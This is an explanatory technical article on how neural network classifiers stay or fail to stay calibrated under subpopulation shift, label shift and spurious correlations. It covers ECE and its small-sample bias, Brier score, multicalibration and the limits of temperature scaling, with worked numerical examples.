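# Calibration of neural networks under subpopulation shift and label noise, and when temperature scaling with ensembles keeps confidence reliable

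## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural network classifiers usually also give a probability that the class they pick is correct. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives a probability of 80%, it should be correct about 80% of the time.

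People use a model's confidence scores to make decisions. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) describes medical imaging systems that pass low-confidence images to a physician. If such a system makes a mistake with high confidence, no one reviews it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) similarly point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a user has little reason to question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence.

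Calibration depends on the population as well as the classifier. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress that the same probabilities can be accurate on one task and useless on the next. Two common threats to calibration are a change in the mix of subgroups between training and use (subpopulation shift) and errors in the recorded labels (label noise).

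### From logits to confidence

For a problem with $K$ classes, a neural network first computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax takes the exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts the first class with confidence 0.665, the probability of that class. The softmax does not guarantee that this confidence matches how often such predictions are correct. Logits of 20, 10 and 0 give the same prediction with confidence above 0.9999.

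Developers split their labelled data into a training set, a calibration set and a test set. The network learns its weights from the training set. After training, developers adjust its confidence using the held-out calibration set and measure the result on the test set. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$, which developers fit on the calibration set. An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, called its members.

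### The definition and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat P$ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

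This condition concerns only the predicted class. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stricter condition, which requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the true class frequencies among inputs that receive that vector. The difference hardly matters with two classes but can be large with a hundred, because a network's confidence in its predicted class may be calibrated while its probabilities for the other ninety-nine are badly wrong.

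Hardly any two examples have exactly the same confidence, so the definition can't be checked directly. Instead, researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a bar for each bin as high as its accuracy. For a calibrated classifier, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars that end below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars that rise above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many examples each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a few examples.

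When Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the bars for an old 5-layer network stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its bars fell well below it.

### Expected calibration error by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ examples in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

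$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the bin's average confidence. Here are 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Examples | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
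| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | +0.10 |

ECE drops the signs and weights by bin size: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09.

The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy on a stated set of examples, so it is positive when the classifier is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Guo and colleagues use the term for this difference within a single bin, but it can be computed on any set. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.77, so the gap is +0.07. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the first bin cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, calibration error is never smaller than the absolute difference between the mean score and the accuracy. However, the gap can be zero even when calibration error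 is large, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

The same cancellation makes ECE depend on the choice of bins. Merging the first two rows into one bin of 50 examples, with average confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.68, lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0.07 without changing any prediction.

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues (2017) tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%. These figures do not apply to all neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers of its time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Berta and colleagues judge that newer architectures have only partly corrected the overconfidence. Their benchmark, which imitates 176 real two-class classifiers of tabular data, has a median calibration error of 0.012.

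### Calibrated and useless

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a classifier gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. It always predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.9, and it is right 90% of the time. The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have the disease.

A second classifier might give a 42% probability of disease to a fifth of the patients and 2% to the rest, matching the actual rates in the two groups. It is also perfectly calibrated. Because both probabilities are below 50%, it still predicts "healthy" for everyone, so its accuracy is also 90%. The two classifiers therefore have the same ECE and accuracy, even though only the second identifies the patients worth a further test.

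The two classifiers differ in ranking, the ability to score sick patients above healthy ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (ties count half). The constant classifier scores 0.5, which is chance. But Afrin and Shihab note that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Halving all of the second classifier's probabilities, to 21% and 1%, preserves its ranking but ruins its calibration.

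Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions during training. Guo and colleagues found that a network's test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% during part of its training while its probabilities got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new data doesn't justify the extra confidence.

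### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two older measures need no bins and do register the difference between the two disease classifiers. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of example $i$ and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as log loss or cross-entropy, looks only at the probability $p_{i,y_i}$ that the classifier gave to the true class:

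$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

For the earlier probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the Brier score is 0.18 and the NLL is 0.41 if the first class is the true one. They are 1.02 and 1.41 if the second class is true, and 1.33 and 2.41 if the third is. ECE treats the last two cases the same because the predicted class is wrong in both. The Brier score takes all classes into account and needs no bins, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe as its advantage over ECE in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. The Brier score and NLL differ most on confident errors. The Brier score of a single prediction is at most 2, while its NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

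Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. As Berta and colleagues recount, the expected value of any such score splits exactly in two:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty that remains given the prediction}$$

The calibration error here is a squared distance for the Brier score and a Kullback–Leibler divergence for NLL, so it is not the ECE. It is zero for both disease classifiers, so their scores come entirely from the second term. The constant classifier has a Brier score of 0.090 and an NLL of 0.325, while the other has a Brier score of 0.064 and an NLL of 0.214. These Brier scores count only the probability of disease, as is usual with two classes. Afrin and Shihab made the Brier score and NLL their main outcomes so that a constant, uninformative predictor would not appear to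 be a good one.

However, neither score measures calibration alone. The second classifier is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet its Brier score is 0.244 among the patients at 42% and 0.020 among those at 2%. The scores differ because outcomes in the first group are harder to predict, so the difference isn't evidence that the model treats that group worse.

### Why ECE misleads on small subgroups

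That leaves ECE for comparing subgroups, although its value depends on the number of examples in each subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, computes ECE separately for each subgroup.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, attribute this bias to a mechanism they call folding. In their illustration, the true calibration error at one level of confidence is +0.010. Estimates from repeated samples scatter around that value, and many are negative. Taking the absolute value makes those estimates positive, which raises the average to 0.025. Where the true error is 0.045, few estimates are negative and the average is 0.047. The inflation is therefore worst for classifiers that are almost calibrated.

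If the true error is zero and the estimate has standard error $\sigma$, the estimate's average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidence near 0.8 on every example, and ECE is measured with five equal-sized bins. In a subgroup of 10,000, each bin holds 2,000 examples, so $\sigma$ is about 0.009 and the measured ECE will be around 0.007. In a minority subgroup of 100, each bin holds 20 examples, so $\sigma$ is about 0.09 and the measured ECE will be around 0.07. Sampling noise alone makes the minority subgroup appear ten times worse calibrated.

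The same effect appears in real data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart attack and measured the calibration error of one fixed model on test samples of different sizes, using a smoothed metric related to ECE. The average error was 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand with 32,000. The model was a logistic regression, but folding comes from the absolute value in the metric, so it affects neural networks just as much. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for analysing models by subgroup, rejects ECE for subgroup comparisons because of this dependence on sample size.

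The choice of bins also affects the estimate of calibration error. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of examples. Networks on easy tasks make most predictions with confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all examples in the top bin and few in each of the others. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers with known calibration error and found that equal-mass bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true value. Using more bins reveals errors that would cancel inside a wide bin, but it leaves fewer examples in each. In the simulations, the best number of bins grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived an optimal number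 from theoretical bounds on the bias.

With fewer than 500 examples, even the best estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tried could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and it needed more than 10,000 to detect 2%. These percentages are root-mean-square errors, so they are not quite on the ECE scale. Many minority groups in test sets have fewer than 500 members.

A faulty estimator can also show a disparity between groups that doesn't exist. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of software that detects faked video, first reported significant differences in ECE between groups of people. These were caused by how the estimator handled tied scores when filling equal-mass bins. After this was corrected, every group's measured ECE fell by a factor of two to four, and no differences remained significant.

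Berta and colleagues get better estimates by fitting a correction to the classifier's probabilities on four fifths of the test data and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the remaining fifth. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average. For two-class problems, their estimates exceeded the true value in 13% to 34% of trials, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that fit and measure on the same data. Their estimates are still biased, but downwards, and they prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting.

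For a small subgroup, the plain calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is often the safer measure. It uses no absolute value, so positive and negative sampling errors cancel on average, and the estimate from a random sample is unbiased at any sample size. It is still noisy. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 0.8, accuracy alone contributes a standard error of 0.04, so an observed gap of +0.05 is weak evidence of overconfidence.

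## Calibration overall and calibration within each subgroup

A classifier can be calibrated on a whole population and miscalibrated in every subgroup of it. It is calibrated within a subgroup $g$ if its confidence matches its accuracy among the members of that subgroup alone. Writing $G$ for the subgroup an example belongs to, the condition is

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p,\; G = g) = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p.$$

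### Why errors in subgroups cancel

Take all the predictions that a classifier makes with confidence $p$. Let $w_g(p)$ be the share of them that come from subgroup $g$, and let $\text{acc}_g(p)$ be the accuracy within that share. If every example belongs to exactly one subgroup, then

$$\text{acc}(p) = \sum_g w_g(p)\,\text{acc}_g(p).$$

The shares add up to one, so subtracting $p$ from both sides gives

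$$\text{acc}(p) - p = \sum_g w_g(p)\,\bigl[\text{acc}_g(p) - p\bigr].$$

Overall calibration only requires the sum on the right to be zero, so the individual terms can be large as long as they cancel.

Suppose a classifier makes every prediction with confidence 0.90. A majority group makes up 90% of the data, and the classifier is right 92% of the time on it. On the minority group, the other 10%, it is right 72% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.90, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. With a minority share of $m$, accuracy is $0.92 - 0.20m$, and the calibration gap is $0.20m - 0.02$:

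| Minority share | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.82 | +0.08 |
| 100% | 0.72 | +0.18 |

The classifier is calibrated only when the subgroups are mixed as in the training data, so a developer who tests it on data with that mix will find an ECE of about zero. Testing the minority separately makes the miscalibration easy to find. Even with only 100 minority examples, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points, a quarter of the 18-point gap.

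Pooling subgroups can hide miscalibration but can't create it. If the same bins are used for the mixture and every subgroup, the mixture's ECE is never larger than the average of the subgroups' ECEs, weighted by their shares. In the example, that average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036, while the mixture's ECE is zero.

When confidence varies, as it does in real data, the weight $w_g(p)$ is the subgroup's share of the predictions at confidence $p$, which may differ from its share of the population. A rare subgroup on which the network is often unsure can supply most of the low-confidence predictions. The subgroups' errors may therefore cancel at some confidence levels but not others.

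If the classifier is calibrated within every subgroup, each term in the sum is zero, so the total is zero for any weights. Conversely, a classifier that stays calibrated at every possible mix of subgroups must be calibrated within each one, because a mix can consist of a single subgroup.

### Three kinds of change in the population

This protection has a condition, which can be stated in the notation of *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper writes the training data as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the deployment data as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and labels within subgroup $g$. Only the proportions change, from $\alpha_g$ to $\beta_g$. *Change is Hard* distinguishes four basic types of shift: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes missing from the training data. For calibration, it is more useful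 to distinguish three cases.

Subpopulation shift can change the proportions of subgroups that all occur in training, though some perhaps rarely. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for misleading cues, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model that is calibrated within each subgroup stays calibrated overall whatever the new proportions, provided that the subgroups themselves stay the same. For example, if a hospital starts to see more patients from one age group, and they are like the patients it saw before from that group, confidence that was reliable in each age group remains reliable overall.

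**Unseen subgroups of a known class.** Here $\alpha_g$ is zero for some subgroup but $\beta_g$ is not. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds such tests from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by grouping its classes into superclasses and splitting the classes in each superclass between the training and test data. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. The Living17 task has 17 superclasses of living things, such as apes and bears, with four subclasses each. Entity30 has 30 superclasses, such as fruit and carnivores, with eight subclasses each.

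Most of the tested networks lost more than 30% in accuracy on the new subclasses. People who sorted the same pictures into two unnamed groups did hardly any worse on the new subclasses, and the difference was within the margin of error on Living17 and Entity30. The new pictures are therefore not inherently ambiguous.

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026), a 50-layer network tested on Living17 was 89.2% accurate on new pictures of the subclasses it had trained on, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On unseen subclasses, its accuracy fell to 56.8% but its confidence only to 84.4%, and its ECE rose from 4.5 to 27.6 percentage points. Adjusting the network's confidence on the familiar subclasses reduced ECE to 2.2 points on those subclasses, but only to 19.6 on the unseen ones. Good calibration on the known subclasses therefore gave little protection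 on the unseen ones. The study did not include Entity30, but results were similar on a companion task with man-made objects.

The loss of accuracy alone does not explain the overconfidence. Su and colleagues corrupted pictures of familiar subclasses, for example with blur or noise, until the network lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen Living17 subclasses. Its confidence fell by an average of 19.0 points on the corrupted pictures, compared with 8.9 points on the unseen subclasses. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels learns to ignore the differences between subclasses, so an unfamiliar subclass produces much the same internal features as a familiar one.

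A network tends to be less overconfident on unseen subclasses when it is trained on more subclasses of the same category. In a larger task with 25 categories, the network stayed calibrated on unseen kinds of dog after training on 117 kinds, but it was very overconfident in categories with only a few training subclasses. The rank correlation between the number of subclasses and overconfidence was −0.82. Su and colleagues also increased the number of subclasses from one to four while keeping the number of pictures per class fixed, which reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subclasses from 31 to 23 points. Their main results come from networks trained from scratch. Starting from a pretrained network reduced this difference from 19.2 to 12.8 points on the 25-category task, so the difference is probably smaller but still present in the pretrained models that most developers now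 use.

**Changed class frequencies.** A disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, define this as label shift: the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. With two classes, Bayes' rule gives the effect exactly. If a fraction $\pi$ of the original patients had the disease and a fraction $\pi'$ of the new ones do, the true odds of disease at any given score are multiplied by

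$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026), malignant cases made up 26.1% of the 3,354 patients used for development and 47.8% of the 739 test patients, which multiplies the odds of malignancy by 2.6. Under pure label shift, if a model calibrated on the development patients gave a test patient a 10% probability of cancer, the actual probability would be 22%, so a "benign" prediction with confidence 0.90 would be right only 78% of the time. A "malignant" prediction with the same confidence would be right 96% of the time. The model would therefore be overconfident when it predicts "benign" and underconfident when it predicts "malignant".

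After temperature scaling, the network's ECE was 0.0059 on the development patients and 0.0391 on the test patients. Multiplying the odds as above reduced the test figure to 0.0238, which suggests that changed class frequencies were part of the cause. The correction used the true share of malignant cases in the test set, which a clinic would not usually know. Some of the remaining difference may be the upward bias of ECE in smaller samples. The development data already gave reason for caution, because Sherif and colleagues also computed ECE by class and got 0.032 for benign and 0.101 for malignant cases, both far above the overall 0.0059.

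In this third case, whether calibration within known subgroups helps depends on why the class frequencies changed. If cancer is more common only because the clinic now sees more patients from an older age group, calibration within age groups is enough. If it has become more common within each age group, every group's probabilities are now wrong. Treating the classes themselves as subgroups doesn't solve this. Among patients with cancer, the cancer rate is 100% at every score, so a model is calibrated within that group only if it always predicts a cancer probability of 1.

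### Multicalibration

Real subgroups overlap, since each person has an age, a sex and a medical history at once. Checking one attribute at a time can miss large errors. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young women, young men, older women and older men, and a classifier has the same confidence in every prediction. If it is overconfident by 10 points on young women and older men and underconfident by 10 points on young men and older women, it is still perfectly calibrated for women, for men, for the young and for the old, because the errors cancel within each of those groups.

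Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to deal with this. It requires calibration within every one of a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a formal version. For a two-class problem with outcome $Y$ and predicted probability $h(X)$, the multicalibration error over a collection $C$ of functions is

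$$\max_{c \in C}\;\Bigl|\,E\bigl[(Y - h(X))\,c(X, h(X))\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

Each function $c$ takes values between −1 and 1 and selects the cases to check. For example, $c$ can equal 1 for young women with a predicted probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0 for everyone else. The expectation is then the average error in that cell multiplied by the cell's share of the population.

That multiplication gives errors in small groups little weight. In the 92%/72% example, the minority contributes 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and the majority 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so an 18-point error in the minority counts the same as a 2-point error in the majority. A group that makes up 1% of the population can't contribute more than 0.01, even if the classifier is completely wrong about it. A low multicalibration error is therefore informative only about groups whose share is much larger than the error.

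Multicalibration need not make predictions worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that any predictor can be corrected step by step until it is multicalibrated, with each step lowering its squared loss, as described in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023). The corrections make the model more complex and require a large amount of data, usually tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection.

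Someone also has to choose the collection $C$ beforehand. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by looking for miscalibrated regions of the input space without a list of groups. Even a very rich collection can only be checked against the available data, so it offers no guarantee for Dalmatians if the data contain none.

### When ordinary training calibrates subgroups

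Models can be calibrated within subgroups without a special method. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a model with nearly the lowest possible loss must also be nearly calibrated within groups, even if the groups were not specified during training.

Their setting has a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, features $X$, a group attribute $A$ and a score $f(X)$ that estimates the probability of "yes". They compare the score with an ideal one, $f^B(x,a) = E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]$, which uses both the features and the group. The excess risk is the expected loss of $f$ minus the expected loss of $f^B$. The miscalibration of group $a$ is the average distance between the score and the true rate of "yes" among members of the group with that score:

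$$\text{cal}_f(a) = E\Bigl[\bigl|f(X) - E[Y \mid f(X), A]\bigr| \;\Big|\; A = a\Bigr].$$

For squared loss, the result is

$$\text{cal}_f(a) \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{excess risk}}{P(A=a)}}.$$

The published theorem has an extra factor of 2 that its proof does not need for calibration. The theorem also covers other losses, including the log loss used to train most neural networks, with a different constant.

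The proof for squared loss uses the fact that the excess risk equals the average of $(f - f^B)^2$. Among group members with the same score, the true rate of "yes" is the average of $f^B$, so the calibration error at that score is the absolute value of the average of $f - f^B$. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the root mean square, so the group's miscalibration is at most the square root of the average of $(f - f^B)^2$ within the group. That average is at most the excess risk divided by the group's share, because the group can't contribute more than the whole excess risk.

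The bound is nearly tight in the earlier example. Suppose the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.90 for everyone, the true rates are 92% in the majority and 72% in the minority, and the features give no further information about the outcome. The excess risk is then 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036. Although this is small, the minority's error is 0.18, close to the bound of √(0.0036/0.1) ≈ 0.19. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 in that group would require an excess risk of at most 0.00004.

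Liu and colleagues name three conditions for low excess risk: a flexible enough class of models, enough training examples, and features that approximately predict the group. For squared loss, they split the excess risk into three parts. The first shrinks with more flexible models and the second with more data. The third is the variance, across groups, of the ideal score for people with identical features, and no score based on those features can reduce it.

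In the example, this variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.0036, which is the entire excess risk. If the features don't reveal who belongs to the minority, 0.90 is the best possible prediction for everyone, and neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind will help. If the features do reveal membership, a network can learn to predict 0.92 for the majority and 0.72 for the minority.

A model can be miscalibrated on a small group even when the features identify that group. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks, and a better proof could not entirely remove this dependence. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which a group with share $p$ has a miscalibration of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$ after training on $n$ examples, while the overall excess risk is at most of order $1/n$. Since $pn$ is the number of examples from the group, a group with fifty examples may remain poorly calibrated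 even if the full training set has a million. For a group that is absent from training, the share is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The theorem also applies when known groups appear in new proportions, because a group's miscalibration depends only on the predictions and outcomes within that group. The theorem's guarantee for a group depends on the group's share of the population on which the excess risk was low.

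The experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. On census records of 48,842 people, the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Calibration curves for men and women, and for racial groups, had overlapping 95% confidence intervals at every score decile, even when the model did not receive the group as a feature. Neural networks satisfy the flexibility condition more easily, but their tendency to become overconfident during training makes it harder to assume that their excess risk is low.

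### Measured differences between subgroups

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans expected AI to affect them, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Their best model was overconfident in every group, by between 0.017 (for "Asian/Other" respondents with some college education) and 0.116 (for Hispanic college graduates). Its average confidence was almost the same across groups, between 0.559 and 0.582, but its accuracy ranged from 0.443 to 0.548. The model used boosted decision trees, so the figures don't transfer directly to neural networks.

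The errors here all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. The overall gap of about 0.05 correctly shows that the model is overconfident, but it understates the overconfidence in some groups and overstates it in others.

These differences may be due to chance. The two groups that differ most, out of 12, have only 144 and 209 members. If we treat them as simple random samples, the difference of 0.099 between them has a standard error of roughly 0.054. By the same calculation, the spread across all 12 groups is about what chance alone would produce if the model were equally overconfident in each. Repeating the random splits doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every split uses the same respondents.

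Rafe and Das also built sets of answers meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. Within a single split, coverage differed by an average of 13.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered groups. Averaging each group's coverage over the 100 splits reduced the gap to 5.6 points, so noise accounted for much of the disparity in any one split. Coverage was lowest for Black college graduates, at 86.7%.

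*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a 2025 analysis of eICU patient data, found that calibration was far worse for African American patients in the public subsample, but only somewhat worse for them in the full sample, where calibration was quite good.

The number of independent people also matters more than the number of predictions. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* found no significant differences between demographic groups, but it used many video frames of only 70 people. Frames of the same person tend to produce similar errors, so the study computed its confidence intervals by resampling people rather than individual frames. Resampling frames would have made the estimates look much more certain than they were. With so few people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the groups are equally well calibrated.

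## How spurious correlations produce confident errors

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. According to a survey of earlier work in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical habits have all misled neural networks. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give a medical example in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Doctors commonly treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with a chest tube, so a network trained on X-rays can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have the condition but no tube, including some not yet diagnosed.

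A network like this can be perfectly calibrated on data that resembles its training data.

### A calibrated classifier with two cues

Suppose a task has two equally common classes and every picture has two cues. The background is a spurious cue that indicates the right class 95% of the time in training, and the animal's shape is a genuine cue that does so 80% of the time. The two cues are independent given the true class.

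The best classifier for the training data multiplies the odds from the two cues, 19 to 1 for the background and 4 to 1 for the shape. When the cues agree, the combined odds are 76 to 1 and the confidence is 76/77 = 0.987. When they disagree, the odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 in favour of the background's class, and the confidence is 0.826. The classifier therefore always predicts the class that matches the background, and the shape affects only its confidence.

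In training, the cues agree in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of pictures. Mean confidence is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.826 = 0.95, the same as the accuracy. The classifier is also calibrated at each of its two confidence levels.

Now keep the classifier fixed and change how often the background is right:

| Background is right | Accuracy | Cues agree | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
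| 95% | 0.95 | 77% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 68% | 0.94 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.91 | +0.41 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.86 | +0.86 |

When the background becomes less reliable, accuracy falls by the same amount, but confidence hardly changes because it depends only on how often the two cues agree.

Testing each background separately would not have exposed the problem, because the classifier's probabilities already account for the background and are perfectly calibrated on training pictures with either one. The miscalibration appears only when subgroups are defined by both background and label. Where the background matches the label, accuracy is 1 and mean confidence is 0.955. Where they conflict, accuracy is 0 and mean confidence is 0.858. The matching subgroup makes up 95% of the training data, so its small underconfidence cancels the large overconfidence in the other. For this reason,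 researchers who study spurious correlations usually define one subgroup for each combination of label and attribute.

A classifier that uses only the shape has confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.80 in both subgroups, so it stays calibrated however the background changes. But on data like the training data, it is 15 points less accurate than a classifier that uses the background, so ordinary training does not favor it.

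A weaker spurious cue also harms calibration. If the background were right only 75% of the time in training, the best classifier would always follow the shape, with confidence 0.92 when the cues agree and 0.57 when they disagree. Once the background becomes uninformative, the classifier still follows the shape and is right 80% of the time whether or not the cues agree. It is now overconfident in the half of cases where they agree and underconfident in the rest.

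### The floor on two-class confidence

With two classes, the predicted class has probability at least 0.5. If a classifier's accuracy $a$ on a subgroup is below 0.5, its calibration gap there is at least $0.5 - a$. The subgroup's ECE is at least as large, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap.

Temperature scaling can't get below this floor. If $d$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, the confidence after scaling is

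$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

For any positive $T$ this is at least 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 as $T$ grows. A positive temperature also keeps the order of the logits, so the accuracy stays the same (a negative one would swap the predicted classes). No positive temperature can therefore calibrate a subgroup with accuracy below 0.5. Averaging several networks doesn't help either, because the two averaged probabilities still add up to one, so the larger is at least 0.5.

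A suitable temperature may not exist even when accuracy is exactly one half. When the background in the example is uninformative, predictions are right 80% of the time if the cues agree and 20% if they disagree. A temperature of about 3.1 lowers confidence from 0.987 to the correct 0.80 when the cues agree, but only from 0.826 to 0.62 when they disagree, which is still far above the correct 0.20.

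With $K$ classes the floor is $1/K$, so it rarely matters in tasks with many classes. Living17 has 17 classes, so its floor is about 0.06.

### Missing, suppressed and anticorrelated features

The effect on confidence depends on how the spurious feature changes. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compares a standard model, which relies on spurious features, with a robust model trained to avoid them. Their logits are $f_{\text{std}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{rob}}(x)$. The paper defines three cases.

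Spurious features are missing if the standard model's logits are all zero on the new data. The robust model's logits still give the right probabilities once multiplied by some positive constant. In the paper's example from Living17, a network might recognise sloth bears by their shaggy manes and then be given images of brown bears and polar bears, which have none.

Features are suppressed if they still point the right way but with a different strength. For some positive $\tau$, the same for both models,

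$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = f(x)) = \text{softmax}(\tau f(x))_y.$$

For example, a model that maps wealth from satellite images may learn features of one country that are less common in another.

Spurious features are anticorrelated if they point to the wrong class. For some positive $\beta$,

$$P(Y = y \mid f_{\text{std}}(X) = f_{\text{std}}(x)) = \text{softmax}(-\beta f_{\text{std}}(x))_y,$$

while the robust model's logits keep their positive sign.

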